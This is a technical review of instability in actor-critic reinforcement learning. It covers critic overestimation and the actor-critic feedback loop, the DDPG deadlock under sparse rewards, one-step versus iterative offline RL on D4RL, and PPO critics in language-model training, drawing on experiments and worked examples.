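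This is the best early evidence that the loop operates in ordinary online training. The change separates the critic errors that steer the actor from the values used in the target, and overestimation shrinks. If overestimation came only from errors common to any critic trained on that data, swapping critics should have made little difference. The test does not show how much of the overestimation requires a changing actor. Measuring that requires a critic trained for a fixed policy, and Fujimoto and colleagues ran that comparison too.

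Their results also show how often DDPG lost what it had learned. They trained a retuned DDPG ten times on each task and reported its highest average return and its average return over the last ten evaluations, which cover the last 50,000 of a million training steps.

| Task | Highest average return | Average over the last ten evaluations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,577 | 8,401 | 2% |
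| Hopper | 1,860 | 1,062 | 43% |
| Walker2d | 3,098 | 2,362 | 24% |
| Ant | 889 | 564 | 37% |

The highest point of a noisy curve always lies above its later average, so a small difference between the two means little. For TD3 on the same four tasks, the difference was between 1 and 7 per cent. The larger falls for DDPG include those on both robots for which Fujimoto and colleagues found inflated values. This suggests a possible link, but they did not report values and returns for individual runs, so nobody can check whether the inflation came before the fall.

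### A stuck actor without overestimation

*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) studies a failure in which the actor behaves as it would in the feedback loop. It moves to an extreme action and gets stuck on a worthless policy, but the critic ends up with no overestimation.

"The problem with DDPG: understanding failures in deterministic environments with sparse rewards" tests DDPG on a task called 1D-Toy. The agent starts at position 0 on a line, and each action moves it by up to 0.1 to the left or right. Any move that would take it below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Any step to the left from the start is enough, so DDPG should solve the task every time, but with its original exploration noise it succeeded in only 94 per cent of runs.

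Poor exploration was an obvious possible cause, because the original noise starts each episode at zero and builds up gradually. Matheron and colleagues replaced this noise with a simpler scheme that took a completely random action on 10 per cent of steps. Half of all random actions go left, so every episode had at least a 5 per cent chance of success on its first step. Across 10,000 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers in a run), about 1 per cent of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

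In every failed run, the actor went right at full speed from every position, even though the agent kept reaching the reward through random actions. After each failed episode of 50 steps, the training batches contained about six rewarded transitions on average.

DDPG's success depended on how soon the agent first found the reward. DDPG succeeded in every run where the agent found it within 50 steps, which was 63 per cent of runs. The success rate fell to 96 per cent when the agent took longer, and to 87 per cent when it found no reward in the first 1,600 steps.

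The actor can start to change before it receives any reward. Matheron and colleagues removed the reward from the task and trained both networks on random states and actions. In ten runs, the actor quickly reached one limit of its action range, choosing either $-0.1$ or $+0.1$ in every state. A newly initialized critic gives scores close to zero, but they vary slightly with the action, and training moves the actor toward the higher scores. The critic's largest score even rose for a while because its estimates share weights. The feedback loop begins in the same way, with the actor following a slope that no reward supports, but without reward the critic soon settled and the error did not grow.

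Now suppose the actor has drifted to the right-hand limit before the agent finds the reward. The critic then learns from the rewarded moves and arrives at

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s + a < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \pi(s) = 0.1 \text{ everywhere.}$$

Both networks are now stuck, because the critic's output already equals its target for every move. A move that earns the reward ends the episode, so its target is 1, and the critic already gives 1. For any other move the target is $0 + \gamma Q(s', 0.1)$, which is 0, and the critic already gives 0. For example, a move from 0.15 to 0.05 brings the agent within one step of the reward, but it gets no credit because the target is computed from the actor's next action, which is to move back to the right.

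The critic's score is zero at the actor's chosen action of 0.1 and for some distance on either side. The slope there is zero, so the actor's gradient is zero too. The critic gives a higher score for going left, but DDPG updates the actor using only the slope at the action it currently outputs.

This critic's $Q$ equals $Q^\pi$ at every state and action, including those missing from the buffer, because an actor that always goes right earns nothing after any move that misses the reward. No value is inflated, and the Bellman residual is zero everywhere. The critic is right about a bad policy, but its values give the actor no direction in which to improve. This deadlock differs from the loop, in which the critic is wrong about the policy and its error grows as the actor follows it.

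Two of Matheron and colleagues' experiments confirm that the mechanisms are different. In the first, they let the optimal policy choose all the actions after 20,000 training steps, so that the agent collected ideal experience from then on. The stuck runs did not recover, because the critic was not overrating any action that the new data could correct. In the second, they replaced the actor's gradient step with a search. The modified algorithm used the critic to score 100 random actions and trained the actor towards the best of them. Its success rate quickly reached 100 per cent. This search maximizes the critic's score more thoroughly than gradient steps do, so it should have made performance worse if overestimation were the problem.

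The same deadlock can occur in any deterministic environment where a reward comes only at the end of an episode. The true value of an action is then $\gamma^N r$, where $N$ is the number of further steps the policy needs to reach the reward $r$. A slightly different action usually leaves $N$ unchanged, so the value is piecewise constant in the action, and the critic's slopes tend towards zero as it becomes more accurate. TD3 can fail in the same way because it uses the same kind of actor update, however well its two critics control overestimation.

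Neural networks make the deadlock rarer than this argument implies. In 1D-Toy the actor drifts right in half of all runs, but only about 1 per cent of runs fail. A network cannot represent a sudden jump, so its estimate usually slopes between 0 and 1, and an actor that is close enough can follow the slope to the reward. Sometimes the estimate overshoots and dips between the actor and the reward, which leaves the actor at a small local maximum.

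If the actor learns much faster than the critic, DDPG behaves like Q-learning. If the critic learns much faster, it converges on the value of the current policy, and the deadlock can then arise. A slower actor gives the critic more time to correct its errors before the actor exploits them, but in a task with sparse rewards it also gives the critic time to become flat across actions.

It is less clear how often the deadlock occurs in realistic tasks. Matheron and colleagues built a version of the half-cheetah that gave a reward only when the robot exceeded a certain speed, and the search-based actor outperformed DDPG's in six runs. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, they then let a good pretrained policy act in one episode out of every 20. This helped DDPG a great deal and did not change the search-based version's performance, but DDPG still did not solve the task. They concluded that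 the actor's update was the main weakness, though they allowed that overestimation and other faults might contribute in a task of this size. The large benefit from better data suggests that missing experience was also part of the problem.

### Instability reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still describe unstable critics in continuous control. Whether this instability is an example of the actor-critic feedback loop depends first on how the actor learns.

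In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with FastTD3, a version of TD3 that gathers experience from many simulations in parallel. Its actor follows the critic's gradient, as DDPG's does, so the same feedback loop can arise. They argue that the critic's training target keeps shifting because it depends partly on the actor, which is itself changing. They think this damages the critic's internal features, with many units becoming inactive and the rest carrying overlapping information, and that the critic's errors then spread to the value estimates and the actor.

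To show that moving targets can do this, they trained an image classifier and reshuffled its labels every 20 epochs (passes through the data). The losses became erratic, more units went silent and the features became less varied. None of this happened with fixed labels. But an image classifier has no actor, and a random reshuffle does not favour high values over low ones. The experiment therefore supports a different mechanism, in which changing targets do harm whatever direction they move in. The feedback loop requires targets that rise at the actions the actor prefers.

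Obando-Ceron and colleagues also describe how values could explode. If a critic's last layer is linear, its score is a weighted sum of its features, so if those features can grow without limit, the score of an action outside the buffer can too. Their remedy keeps the features bounded. In two simulated humanoid tasks, it led to smaller errors against the targets, less disagreement between the two critics and value estimates closer to the returns. All three results are compatible with the loop, and the third is the most relevant. But across five tasks, the remedy brought clear gains when applied to the actor and only moderate ones when applied to the critic alone. If inflated scores were the main problem, one would expect it to help more when applied to the critic.

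*Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (He, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) uses MPO, an algorithm further from DDPG. MPO uses the critic's action values but not their slope. It samples several actions, gives more weight to those the critic scores highly, and fits the actor to the result. An overrated action can still attract an actor trained this way, but only if the actor samples it.

He and colleagues tested MPO on four simulated dog tasks and three humanoid tasks, with three runs of each. They varied how often the algorithm reused its data and how closely the critic's target followed the current policy rather than the older policies that had collected the data. When the learner used each stored sample about 32 times, a target that fully followed the current policy was unstable. A target that ignored the difference between the policies was stable but led to very slow learning, and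 intermediate settings did better than either. When the learner used each sample 16 times or fewer, performance improved as the target moved towards the current policy.

The feedback loop would produce this pattern. A target that follows the current policy contains more of the critic's scores of the actor's own choices, and with heavy data reuse, training continues on those scores for longer before new experience arrives. But He and colleagues designed the experiment to study a different problem, the trade-off between accuracy and random variation when an algorithm corrects old data to fit a new policy, and their explanation predicts much the same curves. They mainly report returns, and a plot of the critic's estimates against actual returns at each setting would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

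### A different kind of critic in language-model training

The phrase "actor-critic instability" also appears in work on large language models, where it usually refers to a different problem. Many developers train these models with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In this setting, the actor is the language model, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one). The critic estimates the reward to expect from the current state, which is the text so far, and does not receive an action as input.

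Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, give a simplified form of the actor's update in which a whole response $\tau$ to a prompt $s$ counts as one action. The update follows the average of

$$\big(R - V(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the reward the response actually received and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction. Training makes a response more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse. The critic's number enters only as a fixed quantity, with no gradient through it, so there is no slope for the actor to climb towards an untried response. If the critic overrates a prompt by 5, every response to it looks worse by 5, and on average the effect cancels. The critic in this set-up also learns from final rewards and not from its own later estimates, which removes the bootstrapping.

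Critic errors can still affect implementations that judge each token separately. These can judge a token by the critic's score of the text after it, so the token looks good if the critic overrates that text. Even so, the model did produce the token, and the batch contains the result.

PPO can still fail badly. Zhou and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, and its reward collapsed repeatedly. When they trained both the actor and the critic only on responses that finished within the length limit, the average reward of those responses rose, but almost every response came to exceed the limit. The critic had learned to predict the reward of finished responses only, so nothing in the update favored finishing within the limit. They traced further instability to prompts with highly variable rewards, which dominated the critic's updates. Both problems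 come from what the critic learns from observed rewards, and they can occur without the actor moving toward actions that the critic overrates.

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a feedback loop between PPO's two networks. The critic's errors bias the actor's updates, and changes in the actor move the values the critic has to track. They derive conditions under which both networks' errors stay under control. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training that violates them need not diverge.

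## How the loop differs from errors about a fixed policy

A critic can overrate even a fixed policy because of too little data, a poor fit or unstable bootstrapping, so an inflated score alone is not evidence of the loop. Finding the cause requires an experiment that holds some parts of training fixed while varying others.

### Three errors with one name

In a hypothetical example, a policy has a true value of 60 from some starting state, and researchers train many critics for it, each with new initial weights and a new sample of data. If the policy collects the data, the critics might estimate its value at between 57 and 63. The differences from 60 are the ordinary errors of fixed-policy evaluation, which come from limited data, an imperfect fit and bootstrapping. To measure only these errors, researchers can freeze a policy, collect new transitions with it, train a critic on them and compare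 the critic's estimates with returns from the simulator.

If some other policy collects the data, the critics' estimates for the same policy might range anywhere from 40 to 80, because the critics have to extrapolate to actions that the data rarely contain. Distribution shift causes this wider spread. To isolate its effect, the control keeps the frozen policy and the amount of data the same and changes only which policy collects the data. The frozen policy has to come from somewhere else, such as a separate training run, because learning from the same data or the same critic would introduce a further error.

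That further error arises when an actor has been trained to maximise one particular critic's scores. Suppose the actor ends at a policy that this critic scores at 80. The actor reached this policy rather than others because the critic scored it highly, so the score probably includes errors in the policy's favour. Here the control is to score the same policy with new critics, trained from scratch on new samples from the same source. These critics make different errors. If they score the policy at 60 on average, the extra 20 in the original score came from using the same critic to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

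Distribution shift and this kind of selection affect the critic's errors differently. Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so critics whose estimates scatter between 40 and 80 can have a large squared error and no bias. Selection raises the average error. But an upward bias doesn't prove selection. In the one-state example, the estimate of a critic trained for an actor frozen at action 1 grows without limit, although nobody used that critic to choose the action. Only the comparison between critics can show whether selection contributed to the bias.

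### A frozen policy on the hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues compared, on the simulated hopper, a fixed policy with one that kept learning from the current critic. They set $\tau$, the fraction of the way that the target network moves towards the trained network at each update, to 0.01, 0.1 or 1. A setting of 1 is equivalent to having no target network. They tracked the critic's average value estimate for a randomly selected state.

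With the fixed policy, removing the target network made the value estimates more volatile, but they converged similarly at all three target update rates. With the learning policy, fast-updating targets led to strong divergence. Divergence was worst at a rate of 0.1, not at 1, which is equivalent to having no target network. Fujimoto and colleagues suggested that a target network updated at 0.1 changes quickly enough for errors to build up, but corrects them more slowly than having no target network would. They described the cause as circular: value estimates diverge when the policy is poor, but the policy becomes poor only if the value estimates are inaccurate.

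This result counts against the simplest explanation of DDPG's instability, that the target depends on the weights being trained. At $\tau = 1$ the target depends fully on those weights, yet the estimates still converged when the policy was fixed. On the hopper, then, divergence required something about the changing policy.

The scope of the conclusion depends on which policy Fujimoto and colleagues froze, but they don't give this detail in the paper, its supplement, or its two earlier versions. An untrained hopper falls almost at once, leaving the critic very little future reward to estimate. A skilled one keeps hopping until the time limit, so errors can accumulate over many more steps. In the one-state example, the critic is stable with the actor frozen at 0.5 but diverges with the actor frozen at 1, so an experimenter who tried only 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the critic is stable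 under any fixed policy.

Testing one frozen policy can therefore show that bootstrapping without a target network does not always cause divergence on the hopper, but not that it never does. A stronger test would freeze several policies from a run that diverged, including the last few before the estimates rose sharply, and train a critic for each on the buffer as it was when that policy was saved.

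Freezing the policy also removes several effects at once. A learning actor drifts away from old data, keeps changing the critic's targets, and follows the critic's gradient, none of which applies to a frozen policy that collected its own data. One could separate these effects by recording the sequence of actors and buffers from a diverging run, then training a second critic on the recording from different initial weights. This critic would face the same old data and changing targets, but no actor would respond to its errors. If it also diverged, a changing policy would be enough to cause divergence. If only the first critic diverged, the likely cause would be the actor's response to that critic's errors. Fujimoto and colleagues did not run this test.

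### One evaluation or many

The causes are easier to separate in offline training because the data stay the same whatever the actor does. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) varied how many times an algorithm evaluates and improves its policy on a fixed dataset, which was collected by a policy they call the behaviour policy, $\beta$.

All of their algorithms follow one template. An evaluation step trains a critic for the current policy, and an improvement step changes the policy to raise the critic's score. In the main comparison, the improvement step maximized

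$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\beta\big),$$

where $\hat\beta$ is an imitation of the behaviour policy and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from it. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the data. The algorithms differ in how often they repeat the two steps:

- The **one-step** algorithm trains a critic for the behaviour policy, improves the policy once against that critic and stops. The critic's targets use only actions that the behaviour policy took, and the algorithm never evaluates the new policy.
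- The **multi-step** algorithm goes through five rounds. In each, it trains the policy for 20,000 gradient steps and then the critic for 200,000, with the new policy's actions in the targets.
- The **iterative** algorithm switches back and forth as DDPG does, with two critic updates for every policy update.

All three algorithms start from the same policy, learned by imitation, and the same critic, which has already had two million updates. Each then makes 100,000 policy updates. Only the multi-step and iterative algorithms use the critic to evaluate a policy other than the one that generated the data.

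Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested them on D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline learning. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-expert" ones add expert data, and the "random" ones come from random actions.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
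| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On the medium data, the algorithm that stops after one evaluation scores highest on every robot, beating the iterative version by 29 points on the hopper. On the random data, the iterative version does better on the half-cheetah and the hopper, although every score there is poor.

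Bad tuning probably doesn't explain the gap on medium data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ for each algorithm and picked the best by running the policies in the simulator. Their iterative version lacked refinements such as a second critic, but on medium data it scored about as well as the best published iterative methods they compared it with, which reached 58.8 on the hopper and 46.3 on the half-cheetah. On halfcheetah-random the best published score was 35.4, so iteration can do better there than the table shows.

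The learning curves show that the iterative algorithm often improved at first and then crashed. A large $\alpha$ prevented the crash by holding the policy close to the data, but then all three algorithms performed about equally well. The one-step algorithm worked over a much wider range of $\alpha$ and usually did best with a smaller value than the others needed.

### Residuals as a false reward

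Why should further evaluation make a policy worse? Brandfonbrener and colleagues begin with the identity derived earlier, in which the critic's error is the discounted sum of its residuals along the policy's path. They then add an assumption: the residual $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the same for every policy that the algorithm evaluates on the dataset. With that assumption, the critic's estimate becomes

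$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The residual now acts as an added reward. The critic is correct about a different task, in which the reward for each action is $r + \varepsilon$, and the actor improves at that task. The two tasks nearly agree where data are plentiful, because $\varepsilon$ is small there. But $\varepsilon$ can be large where data are scarce, and the actor can increase its return on the altered task by going wherever $\varepsilon$ is large and positive.

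Suppose actions missing from the data have a residual of 0.5, all other residuals are zero, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A critic for the behaviour policy overestimates the value of such an action by 0.5, because that value is for taking the action once and then following the behaviour policy. If the policy changes to take such an action at every step and the algorithm evaluates this new policy, the residuals add up to an overestimation of $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. A one-step algorithm can still choose a bad action because of the 0.5 error, but the error doesn't grow to 50 because the algorithm never evaluates the new policy.

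Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. It doesn't need identical residuals, only strongly correlated ones, and they give two reasons to expect that. Residuals depend mainly on the data, which stay the same, and each new evaluation starts from the previous critic's weights, which carry old errors forward. (They expect fresh data to prevent the problem in online training.)

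Treating the residual as a fixed false reward is still an approximation. In the one-state example with $\theta = 1$, the residual at action 1 falls from 2.1 to 1.2 when the actor moves from action 0.5 to action 1. A fixed false reward can explain how a policy comes to prefer worthless actions, but not how estimates grow without limit, because that requires the residuals to grow too.

A small experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues meets the assumption exactly. It uses a 15 by 15 grid in which moves are deterministic. Any action in the top-right corner gives a reward of 1. Actions in the cells along the left and bottom walls give random rewards from a normal distribution with mean $-0.5$ and standard deviation 1, so they are bad on average but sometimes give a high reward. The behaviour policy, a mixture of 20 per cent optimal and 80 per cent random behaviour, collected 100 trajectories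 of 100 steps each. The learner knew where every move led and estimated only the rewards, which it stored in a table, so there was no neural network to extrapolate badly. All of the error came from chance in the sampled rewards, and every policy was evaluated with the same samples.

Some bad actions are bound to look good in such data. If the behaviour policy tried a wall action only once, the chance that its average sampled reward is positive is 31 per cent. With four tries the chance is 16 per cent, and with a hundred it is practically zero. If an action's sampled rewards average $+0.5$, then at the experiment's discount factor of 0.9 a policy that could repeat it forever would seem to be worth 5, while its true value would be $-5$. The genuine rewards are worth much less than 5 from far away. The bottom-left corner is 28 moves from the top-right one, so from there they are worth at most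 $10 \times 0.9^{28}$, or about 0.5.

In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted, the policy's true value peaked after one improvement. Further rounds reused the same lucky samples, spread their inflated values across the grid and drew the policy towards them. Repeated optimization against persistent errors is enough to cause this, even without an actor network or gradients.

Some theory also supports taking a single step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues adapt an earlier result on cautious policy updates, which guarantees that the new policy's return is at least the old one's, plus the gain that $Q^\beta$ predicts, minus a penalty for how far the policy has moved. The penalty includes the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so improvement is guaranteed only for very small changes. In practice they replace the factor with the tuned $\alpha$. They know of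 no similar guarantee for algorithms that go on to evaluate the new policy.

### The same policy under a fresh critic

The gridworld shows that error exploitation can happen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether it happens to neural networks on a benchmark task by running the control that replaces the critic and keeps the policy.

They trained the iterative algorithm on halfcheetah-medium and saved the policy every 5,000 gradient steps. For each saved policy, they then trained a new critic from random weights for a million steps. They trained it only on new data, 1,000 trajectories collected by running the imitated behaviour policy in the simulator, which matched the original dataset in size. To estimate the true values, they took 1,000 state-action pairs from the original dataset, ran the saved policy three times from each and averaged the returns. They could then compare the new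 critic's errors on these pairs with those of the critic the actor had trained against.

The critic from training overestimated values, and the fresh critic did not have the same upward bias. However, the fresh critic's squared error still tended to increase as training went on and the policy moved further from the data. Across 90 policies from runs with different seeds and values of $\alpha$, a larger KL divergence from the behaviour policy was associated with a larger squared error in the fresh critics.

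The upward bias was particular to the critic that had guided the actor. The fresh critics learned from the same kind of data and evaluated the same unfamiliar policy, so they would have shown the same bias if networks tended to overestimate unfamiliar actions in general. They made larger errors, as expected under distribution shift, but those errors were not biased upwards in the same way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model's error on its training data is misleadingly low because training selected the model to fit those data.

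In the two-critic version of DDPG that Fujimoto and colleagues tried, the critics shared a replay buffer and each was used to compute the other's targets. The control removes both connections by using separate data and separate training.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the errors on 1,000 pairs from the dataset, so the actions were ones the behaviour policy had taken, not ones the actor would now choose. The original critic had trained directly on those transitions, so an upward bias there most plausibly came from the targets, which contain the critic's scores of the actor's next actions. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the whole cycle, including the spread of inflated scores back to the dataset's actions, and not just about the actor's tendency to choose overrated actions.

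A weakness of the control is that the fresh critic had both new data and new weights, so the comparison can't show whether the bias persisted through the reused data or the carried-over weights. Two more critics would separate these explanations: one trained from scratch on the original data, and one that kept its old weights but received new data. If the critic trained from scratch showed the bias, the original data would be enough for it to persist.

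The new data may have differed from the old in another way, because an imitation of the behaviour policy collected them. A penalty kept the actor close to that same imitation, so the new trajectories might cover the actor's choices slightly better than the original ones did. The test also covers only one dataset, with three training seeds, and it reports histograms rather than an average bias. It is still the most direct evidence that part of a critic's overestimation comes from the critic being used to choose the policy, because the test holds the policy fixed and the bias changes with the critic.

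The larger scatter in the fresh critics is a separate problem, and making the critic independent of the actor would not solve it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite proofs that the data needed to evaluate a different policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps ahead, even when the critic's features can represent the right answer and the data cover the task well. These proofs are worst-case results for linear critics. In the half-cheetah experiment, a large $\alpha$ kept the squared error down, but only by keeping the policy so close to the data that re-evaluating it added little.

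### Why broad data favours iteration

The one-step algorithm does not always perform best, because repeated evaluation spreads true information about rewards in the same way that it spreads errors. The one-step algorithm uses a critic for the behaviour policy, and when that policy is bad, the critic contains very little of this information.

A task might give a reward of 1 only after ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, with no discounting. Under random behaviour, a correct first choice leads to the reward with probability 1/512. A perfect critic for that behaviour would score the correct first action at about 0.002 and the wrong one at 0, and an error of 0.01 would hide the difference. The last choice is easy to learn because its two actions are worth 1 and 0. If one improvement step gets the last five choices right, a correct fifth choice is worth 1 instead of 1/32 in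 the next evaluation. Each round makes earlier choices easier to learn, but the one-step algorithm doesn't benefit because it stops after the first improvement.

Random data also cover many actions, which keeps the residuals small, so iteration has less false reward to spread. Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated both effects in their gridworld by replacing the optimal 20 per cent of the behaviour policy with the worst possible policy, which always heads down and to the left. The new data included many more visits to the noisy walls, so the reward estimates there became more accurate. There were fewer visits to the good corner, so less information about it spread through the behaviour policy's critic to the rest of the grid. With the same number of trajectories and the same $\alpha$, several steps now did far better than one.

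They also mixed the random and medium datasets for the half-cheetah in seven proportions, keeping the total size constant. The iterative algorithm did better on purely random data, but the one-step algorithm overtook it with surprisingly few medium trajectories in the mix. The experiment doesn't fully explain this change, because adding medium trajectories both narrows the range of actions in the data and gives the one-step critic a better policy to build on, and either could favour stopping early.

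### Replications and disputes

Goo and Niekum (2021) tested another one-step method in *You Only Evaluate Once* and reached similar results. The method was competitive with iterative algorithms on many D4RL datasets, but it scored 4.5 on halfcheetah-random. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an iterative method that lowers the critic's scores for actions outside the data, scored 35.4 on the same dataset.

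Goo and Niekum also removed the actor from CQL's critic targets by using the next action recorded in the dataset instead of the actor's, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Across six hopper and walker datasets, the average score was 58 with the change and 54 without it. The score fell from 78.8 to 65 on walker2d-medium and rose from 63 to 83 on walker2d-medium-expert. With only three seeds per dataset, these differences are uncertain, but CQL gained no clear advantage from evaluating its own changing policy. Goo and Niekum attribute this to CQL's penalty, which they say was so strong that the critic ended up close to one for the behaviour policy even when its targets used the actor's actions.

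Goo and Niekum also show that a single evaluation is not safe in itself, because the improvement step still has to score actions that the data may not contain. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) describes one-step methods as avoiding distribution shift entirely, but this is true of the critic's targets, not of the improvement step. Goo and Niekum trained a critic for the behaviour policy with no penalty on actions outside the data. It was accurate for actions in the data, but for others it largely ignored the action and returned something close to the value of the state. The policy built on it scored 2.7 on hopper-medium, while their full method, which lowers the critic's scores for untried actions, reached 71.9. Feedback did not cause this failure, because the critic never learned from the actor's choices.

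A later retest casts doubt on the idea that iteration is inherently worse on medium data. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained actors with a single objective, which favours actions that are both likely in the data and highly scored. It paired this objective with either a critic that evaluated only the behaviour policy or one that evaluated the changing policy. In both cases, it used the lower of two critics' scores.

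| Dataset | Critic for the behaviour policy | Critic for the changing policy |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| hopper-medium | 96.4 | 101.3 |
| walker2d-medium | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 52.7 | 86.7 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| antmaze-large-play | 10.4 | 70.3 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 12.7 | 72.1 |

On hopper-medium, the 29-point advantage that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for one step has become a 5-point disadvantage. Their ranking therefore depends on how well the iterative algorithm controls its critic, and their iterative algorithm had a single critic with only the KL penalty to protect it. This is consistent with their explanation, since an algorithm that limits overestimation has less error to exploit. But the scores in their table measure particular algorithms, not a fixed loss in performance from iterating.

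The lower rows come from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The recorded trajectories are far from optimal, so a good policy has to join pieces of different ones. This requires a chain of improvements, which a single evaluation can't produce, and the gap reaches 60 points in the large mazes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' original one-step method scored almost zero on all four of these datasets in the same paper. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (2022) also used an iterative version of its method for AntMaze. On the locomotion tasks, where the two critics nearly tie, the 2025 paper suggests that the recorded behaviour may be better than researchers had assumed, in which case iteration could improve on it only slightly.

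"One step" can also refer to the actor's update alone, as it does in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* by Choi, Cho and Hong (2026). They trained a chain of four actors on D4RL. The first stayed close to the actions in the data, and each later one stayed close to the actor before it. Only the first supplied actions for the critic's targets, and only the last controlled the robot. They compared the chain with TD3+BC, a version of TD3 in which a single actor does both jobs, as is usual, with a penalty for leaving the data.

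The chain averaged 79.9 and TD3+BC 41.9 over a middle range of settings for how far the policy may move in total. Choi and colleagues also measured how far each actor's actions were from the recorded ones. The chain's first actor stayed closer to the data than TD3+BC's target actor, while its last actor moved further away than TD3+BC's deployed actor. So a policy can move far from the data and still do well if a more cautious policy supplies the targets. This fits the view that overrated actions do much of their damage by entering the targets. But Choi and colleagues did not measure either critic's accuracy, and the distances come from fewer runs than the scores.

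They also repeated the exercise with a critic from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions in the dataset, so no actor can influence its targets. On the expert data for the hopper and the half-cheetah, at one setting, a single actor trained against this critic kept a high return, while the returns of the final actors in longer chains collapsed. The critic's training was the same in both cases. An actor can therefore ruin its policy even when the critic never learns from the actor's choices, so a crash in returns alone does not show that there is a feedback loop.

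## How generalization inside the critic can keep values growing

A critic's estimates can keep growing after the actor has stopped changing, as in the one-state example. The *deadly triad* is the combination of function approximation (estimates that share weights), bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together can make value estimates diverge. This can happen even when the policy is fixed, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 example.

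### The one-state example with a frozen actor

In that example, the critic's estimate is $Q(a) = 2\theta a$, the buffer contains only the action 0.5, and the actor's action increases from 0.5 to 1 over five rounds. To separate the two networks' contributions, we can run the same critic updates with a fixed actor. The table gives the critic's score for the untried action 1.

| Critic updates | Actor frozen at 0.5 | Actor free to move | Actor frozen at 1 |
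|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 90.8 | 105.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4,270 | 4,950 |

If the actor is frozen at 0.5, the critic still overrates action 1, but the error stays the same size. If the actor is frozen at 1 instead, the score grows from the first update and stays above the score in the original example, where the actor took five rounds to reach 1. The growth therefore depends on the actor's position, not its movement. If the actor returned to 0.5 after the fifth round and stayed there, the critic's weight would fall from 1.30 back towards 1.

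In the original example, the growth in value comes mostly from the actor at first and gradually shifts to the critic. Over the first five rounds, the critic's score of the actor's current action rises by 1.60. The actor's moves up the slope account for 1.07 of that, and changes in the critic's weight account for 0.53. The actor contributes 0.20 of the 0.22 rise in the first round and 0.19 of the 0.41 rise in the fifth. From the sixth round on, the entire rise comes from changes in the critic's weight.

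The actor also determines the direction of the growth. Suppose the actor is frozen at 1 but the weight starts at $-0.2$. The same updates now drive the weight down without limit, to about $-165$ after a hundred updates. A free actor would prevent this because the critic's slope would be negative, so the actor would move away from action 1. After 22 rounds it would be below 0.556, where the critic's update contracts. The weight would never fall below $-0.23$, and after 36 rounds it would be positive again, so the actor would turn back towards action 1. A critic on its own can diverge in either direction, but an actor that climbs the critic's slope moves away from actions whose scores are falling, so only upward growth can continue.

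### The neural tangent kernel and the eigenvalue test

Extending this to a network with many weights requires the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much an update at one input changes the output at another. It is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, written $k$ in the formula by Achiam and colleagues given earlier.

For the one-state critic, the gradient of $2\theta a$ with respect to $\theta$ is $2a$, which is 1 at the stored action, 0.5, and 2 at action 1. The kernel between two actions is the product of their gradients, so it is $1 \times 1 = 1$ between the stored action and itself, and $1 \times 2 = 2$ between the stored action and action 1. An update on the stored action therefore adds twice as much to the estimate at action 1 as to the estimate at 0.5.

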